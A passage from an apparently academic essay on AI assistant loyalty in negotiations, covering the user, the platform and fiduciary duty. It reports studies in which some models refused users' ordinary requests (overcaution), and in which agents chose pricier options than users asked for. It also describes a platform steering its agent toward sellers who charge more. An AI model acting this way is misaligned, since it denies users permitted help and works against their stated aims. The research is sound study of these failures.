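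Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations of this kind. Nine failed in at most about 20% of cases, one did somewhat worse, and three failed in more than half. Those three rarely leaked anything and mostly failed by refusing their own users' requests, such as a request to summarize the user's own notes. Li and Shi's methods for improving loyalty reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Wang (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, also found that neither general capability nor existing alignment training guarantees loyalty, although further training cut leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in small models.

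An assistant can also fail its user when there is no opponent. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) tested 13 agents on choosing flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight systematically chose more expensive options for users who seemed wealthier, even though the requests were identical. Some did so even after the user had asked for the cheapest option. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this, so the problem was a failure to put the user's stated aim first, not loyalty to someone else.

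#### The user with the assistant

If Mira and her assistant count as one agent, the assistant's loyalty is internal to that agent, like a hand's service to the rest of the body. The pair's preference for Mira over Joe is then closer to self-interest than to partiality.

The pair can still be partial to other people. If Mira has promised her niece first refusal on the kiln, the pair should offer it to the niece before Joe, because of Mira's promise and perhaps her love for her niece. This kind of partiality therefore requires at least one member of the pair to have a mind.

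#### The platform

The platform consists of the company and all the assistants it runs, including Mira's and Joe's. It has no obvious reason to prefer either user, and it can avoid the dilemma by having both assistants reveal their secrets.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an arrangement of this type. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Of the pairs who received a proposal, 87% adopted it, and they were more satisfied with their final agreement than pairs without this help. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

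The timing helps explain why people might speak freely. Once Mira and Joe have fixed a price, neither can use the other's deadline to move it, so the £50 is no longer at stake and both can collect their £30. Because both must agree, this procedure follows Parfit's revision rather than the simpler rule of maximising the total. A platform that maximised the total would make a change that cost Mira £20 and saved Joe £40. Under the procedure Yang and Nyarko tested, Mira could refuse that change unless Joe compensated her.

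The platform may still favour some users unintentionally. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let versions of the company's model Claude buy and sell their belongings. In two simulated markets, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker version to represent them. On average across all the markets, the stronger version sold a given item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People rated the two versions' deals almost equally fair, so those with the weaker version seem not to have noticed their disadvantage.

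Even if both versions of the assistant had been completely loyal to their users, the users with the weaker one would still have done worse. If a platform sold the better model at a higher price, it would in effect favour the users who paid for it. Under Goodin's condition, assistants may bargain hard for their own users only if everyone has a competent assistant, and a much weaker one may not be competent enough.

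The platform can also favour itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose platform has told it to prefer certain sellers even when they charge more. In Mira and Joe's case, suppose she would accept £600, he would pay £900, and the platform takes a 10% commission. The platform would earn £60 at the lower price and £90 at the higher one, so it has a reason to steer Joe's assistant towards a bad deal.

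In law, a *fiduciary* is someone who exercises judgement over another person's important interests and must put those interests first. The standard example is a trustee. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford HAI policy brief from August 2026, argues that developers and deployers of consumer agents should have a duty of loyalty, and that nothing currently requires them to disclose their conflicts of interest.

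Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers already owe this duty morally to people who have come to rely on an assistant over time. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. Similarly, the platform would be disloyal to Joe if its commission influenced his assistant, even if he paid no extra. This breach, like the hospital mail system's disclosure of a patient's record, requires neither harm nor a bad motive. We can check for it by examining how the company sets up and trains its assistants. Lange assigns the duty to the company, which can answer for it, rather than to the software.

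It is less clear that one company can be loyal to both Mira and Joe. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. Yang and Nyarko describe a related debate in which Khan and Pozen object that a platform cannot be loyal to its users and also meet its duty to its shareholders. Tuch replies that fiduciary law routinely governs people who serve several principals.

#### What happens as the boundary widens

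| Agent | Whom it favours | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's assistant | Mira over Joe | The role the company gave it |
| Mira and her assistant | Mira, and people she cares about or has made promises to | Mira's interests, relationships and promises |
| The whole platform | Its users over outsiders, and perhaps itself over its users | Its promises to users and its commercial interests |

An agent with a wider boundary can still be partial, but towards a larger group. If Joe used a rival platform, Mira's platform could side with her against him. An agent that included every platform, buyer and seller would have no outsiders to disfavour, just as a constraint on "your own" killings leaves out no killings once one owner has all the lorries. Such an agent could still give each person a loyal assistant as a division of labour, for the reasons Goodin gives.

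Whether the platform can have a particular duty to Mira depends on whether that duty involves comparing her with anyone else. The platform can promise both Mira and Joe that it will never reveal their price limits without permission, and keep both promises. It owes this to each of them because of what it told them, however many other users it has. But it cannot both put Mira's interests ahead of Joe's and put Joe's ahead of Mira's. The most it can offer is a separate assistant for each of them, protected from interference on behalf of the other user or the company.
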